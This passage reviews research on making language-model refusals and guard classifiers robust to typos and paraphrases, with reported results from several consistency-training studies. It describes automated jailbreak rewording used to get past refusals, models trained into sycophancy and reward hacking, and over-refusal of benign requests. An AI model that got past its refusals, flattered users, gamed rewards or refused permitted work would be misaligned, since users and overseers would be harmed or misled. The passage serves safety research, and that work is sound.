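| Own answers | 5.7 | 24.5 | 85.4 |
| Own internal states | 38.1 | 11.7 | – |

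Training on its own answers made Gemini safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but also made it refuse more benign requests. The opposite happened with Gemma 3 27B and the smaller Gemma 3 4B, which were less safe but refused fewer benign requests. Gemma 3 4B answered 27.0% of harmful requests and refused 10.8% of benign ones after training on its own answers, compared with 11.3% and 17.2% after training on an older model's answers. Neither source of answers consistently made the models better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

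The training data contained only refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect adding benign examples to reduce over-refusal, as matched examples did in other experiments. The benign tests contained only 191 prompts. The harmful tests mixed familiar framings with new ones, so their scores do not measure performance on held-out changes alone.

The clearest advantage of using the model's own answers was in capability. The gain on MMLU was only 0.5 to 1.6 points in these experiments, but it was much larger when the team trained Gemini against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Training on older answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered Gemini's MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on its own answers lowered it only to 89.1%. A developer who adds typos to an old refusal dataset could therefore make the model less capable because of the old answers, even if the typos do no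 harm.

### Correcting the answers a model actually gives

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue that training on fixed answers makes a model memorise the examples. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the altered prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean prompt and rates each token of that answer. For token yₜ, the training signal is

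log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, c(x)) − log p₀(yₜ | earlier tokens, x)

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. If the model gives a token a 50% chance and the copy gives it 5%, the difference is about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If they agree, the difference is zero. The model thus gets feedback on mistakes it really makes, but each step takes more computation because it has to generate new answers.

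Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others with the same style of reframing. The original models answered 32% to 38% of the test requests. After training with either fixed answers or the on-policy method, they answered 0% to 4%.

They then used a harder test, in which a second model learned to reword requests to get past each trained model. The second model had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. In the table, a request counts as answered if any attempt worked.

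| Model and training | Harmful answered, % | Science (GPQA), % | Maths (MATH-500), % | Following instructions (IFEval), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Fixed answers | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| On-policy | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Fixed answers | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| On-policy | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
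| gpt-oss-20b, original | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| Fixed answers | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| On-policy | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

This is much stronger evidence of transfer than most typo tests provide, because both the requests and the wording were new and the second model was searching for weaknesses. But "minimal" understates the loss of capability. On-policy training lowered Qwen3 8B's scores by 21.6 points in maths and 19.2 in science, and all three models became worse at following instructions.

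When trained on fixed answers, gpt-oss-20b lost nearly all its maths ability, so its perfect safety score means little. A model that can barely answer anything will not answer harmful requests either. The comparison also favours the on-policy method in one respect, because training on fixed answers used a learning rate ten times as high. Han and colleagues give no benign refusal rates for this experiment, so the results cannot show whether the on-policy method closes a gap.

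### Which part of the model to match

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also tests matching two other parts of the model. One version matches the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The other matches activity in the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

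| What training matched | WildJailbreak, % | JBB, % | ClearHarm, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23 | 23 | 35 |
| Written answers | 25 | 23 | 36 |
| MLP activity | 23 | 25 | 37 |
| Attention weights | 25 | 16 | 27 |

Matching written answers did not help on average in Gautam and colleagues' study, although it had worked well for Irpan and colleagues. Gautam and colleagues had only 65 to 175 suitable examples per model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Han and colleagues got large improvements from 100 requests.

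Matching attention had opposite effects on different models, which the average does not show. On ClearHarm, it lowered the rate for Gemma 3 4B from 51% to 23% but raised it for Qwen3 4B from 6% to 27%. This training may do more harm than good for a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request.

Matching attention also worked far better on the type of sycophancy it was trained to reduce than on another type. It removed about 98% of the effect of a user's wrong suggestion on questions similar to those in training, but lowered the sycophancy rate on a separate test only from 90% to 84%. Consistency training can evidently overfit to the changes it trains on, as noise augmentation can.

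Training for one kind of consistency can weaken refusals. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. Afterward, it answered 87% of harmful ClearHarm requests, up from 49%. They suggest that it learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Training only on misspelled benign prompts could weaken refusals in a similar way, so the data should include harmful prompts that the model refuses.

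### When the answer to the clean prompt is wrong

Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a noisy prompt as it does to the clean version. If the model answers a correctly spelled harmful request, the training teaches it to answer the misspelled version too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by discarding harmful requests that the model did not refuse in their plain form.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained flaws into open models and then applied seven consistency methods to test what can happen when the starting behaviour is bad. One flaw was sycophancy about maths, where a model confirmed a user's wrong answer. Matching written answers raised the rate of this sycophancy by 10.0 percentage points, and matching internal states raised it by 18.8.

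The same two methods also lowered the rate of reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, by 48.5 and 55.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviors that stay stable when the prompt changes and weakens those that don't. If so, its effect on how a model responds to prompts with typos would depend on whether the model's refusals or its harmful answers are more stable. A developer could measure this before training.

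Consistency training also had a side effect on harmful requests unrelated to the trained flaws. The average score on StrongREJECT, which scores harmful answers from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Further fine-tuning on data without refusals may partly explain this. Either way, the increase is a reason to retest clean harmful prompts after any consistency training.

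### Equal scores for paraphrases

Guard models can also be inconsistent. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report that one guard gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." but only 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." Both are chatbot refusals, so a guard should treat them alike.

Their remedy needs no human labels. A language model paraphrases a chatbot's answer and filters out versions that change its meaning. The guard scores the n remaining versions, and a program turns these scores into a single target p̂. Training then minimises

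(1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the score for paraphrase i.

Using the average as the target produced very few changed labels, but it pushed the guards towards calling everything safe and lowered their accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Pinneri and Louizos instead adjust the target for outliers. They use the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few look much less safe, and the 40th otherwise.

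The table shows how often at least one paraphrase changed the guard's label, averaged over answers that the guard first rated unsafe, uncertain or safe. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Labels changed, before, % | Labels changed, after, % | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 | 24.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
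| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 | 18.2 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 | 9.1 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 | 15.2 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 | 15.7 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 | 6.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 |

Labels became more stable without a material loss of accuracy. However, the averages overstate how often labels change in ordinary use because they weight the three groups equally, even though paraphrases changed the label for fewer than 1% of answers that the guards had confidently rated safe.

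The rate of label changes in the uncertain group may be an unreliable measure. Rescaling ShieldGemma's scores, without moving the threshold between safe and unsafe, cut that rate from 50% to 3%. This rescaling cannot change any label, so the rate must have fallen because answers moved between groups. Some of the improvement from training could have the same cause.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Labels became more stable in 14 of 18 comparisons. But three of the six guards became less stable on answers first rated as confidently safe. Granite Guardian 8B changed its label for 26.9% of these answers after training, up from 18.9%.

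These paraphrases were all of chatbot answers, not user prompts. The method would be simple to adapt to typos, since a program could produce several misspelled copies of a prompt and the guard could be trained to score them alike. It might even work better with light typos than with paraphrases, because light typos are less likely to change the meaning.

### Correcting spelling before classification

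A developer can also leave the safety model unchanged and correct misspellings in the prompt before passing it to the model. Removing most of the misspellings would make it harder for the model to treat them as a sign of harm. This would also work with a guard model that the developer cannot retrain.

The main drawback of a spelling corrector is that it can introduce errors into correct text. Suppose users misspell 20 words in 1,000, and a corrector fixes 16 of them. If it also wrongly changes 0.5% of the 980 correct words, it adds about five errors, leaving nine in total. If it wrongly changes 2% of them, it leaves about 24 errors, more than the original 20. In this example, the corrector adds more errors than it fixes once it changes more than about 1.6% of correct words.

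The errors a spelling corrector introduces may also be more harmful than the typos it replaces. A misspelled word looks odd, and the model can often work out what it should be, but a wrong correction is usually a real word that doesn't look odd. If the corrector changed "bom" to "bomb", the engineer's question about a bill of materials would look dangerous. It could also wrongly change names, product codes, slang and dialect spellings.

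OCR correctors had similar problems. In Uzbek documents, Qwen2.5 7B rewrote codes that were already correct, and Singh's Hindi corrector made the output of unfamiliar recognisers worse. A corrector trained on one group's typos might likewise work badly for other users.

A safer design would send the corrected text only to the guard and let the chatbot read the original. The guard could check both versions and flag the prompt if either looked harmful. That would catch more harmful prompts, but if the guard wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts in each version, checking both could wrongly flag up to 2%. A fair test would compare this design with a guard that checks only one version, with both set to the same false-alarm rate.

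### Varying the tokens or reading bytes

Most language models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds words by merging neighbouring pieces of text in a fixed order. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of these merges during training, so the word "development" might reach the model as one token in one example and as "develop" and "ment" in another. The model learns to understand correctly spelled words in fragments, without the developer having to predict any typos.

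BPE-dropout addresses only part of the problem. A typo changes a word's letters as well as how the word splits into tokens, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments the changed letters did more harm than the splitting. The large rotations that David and colleagues measured at the position of a typo came only from typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so more training on split words would probably do little to reduce them.

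A byte-level model reads text as the bytes that encode its characters, so a typo does not change how the rest of the word is split. The drawback is that the model has to process longer sequences ("development" takes 11 bytes instead of one token), although some designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes internally. A developer also can't easily switch a finished model to bytes, because the model learns its representation of text during pre-training.

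Models that read text letter by letter are not necessarily robust to noise. Belinkov and Bisk's translation networks built words from characters but still handled typos badly when trained only on clean text, and Singh's corrector was a byte-level model. The TokSuite results are more favourable to small units of text, but they concern general tasks. None of these experiments measured refusals.

### How the remedies compare

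| Remedy | What the developer must know about the noise | Cost on clean input | Evidence on held-out noise | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of training examples | Likely kinds and rates of error | Usually small if clean text stays in training | Good for similar errors, weak for different ones | Helps one probe and some classifiers; untested on a chat model's refusals |
| Consistency with the model's own answers | Changes to train on, and which clean answers are good | Benign refusals up 4 to 18 points in three models | Tests mixed familiar and new framings; no typos | Large gains in two studies, none on average in a third |
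| On-policy consistency | The same | Up to 22 points lost in maths | Strong for new wording; no typos | Almost no harmful answers; benign refusals not reported |
| Matching internal states | Changes that leave text to align | Benign refusals between 2 points lower and 6 higher in two models | Weak on a different sycophancy test; no typos | Smaller or inconsistent gains |
| Equal guard scores for paraphrases | Ways to reword without changing the meaning | Accuracy from 0.1 points lower to 3.3 higher | Mixed on new styles; no typos | More stable labels for chatbot answers |
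| Fixed suffix for a probe | Nothing about particular errors | None measured; detection improved | Worked without typo training, but only for edits near the end | Better detection; cannot change refusals |
| Spelling correction | Users' language, vocabulary and typical errors | New errors in correct text | Poor transfer between OCR systems in one study | No direct test |
| BPE-dropout | Nothing about particular errors | Not measured for refusals | Indirect; does not address wrong letters | No direct test |
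| Byte-level model | Nothing about particular errors | Longer sequences and new pre-training | Mixed on general tasks | No direct test |
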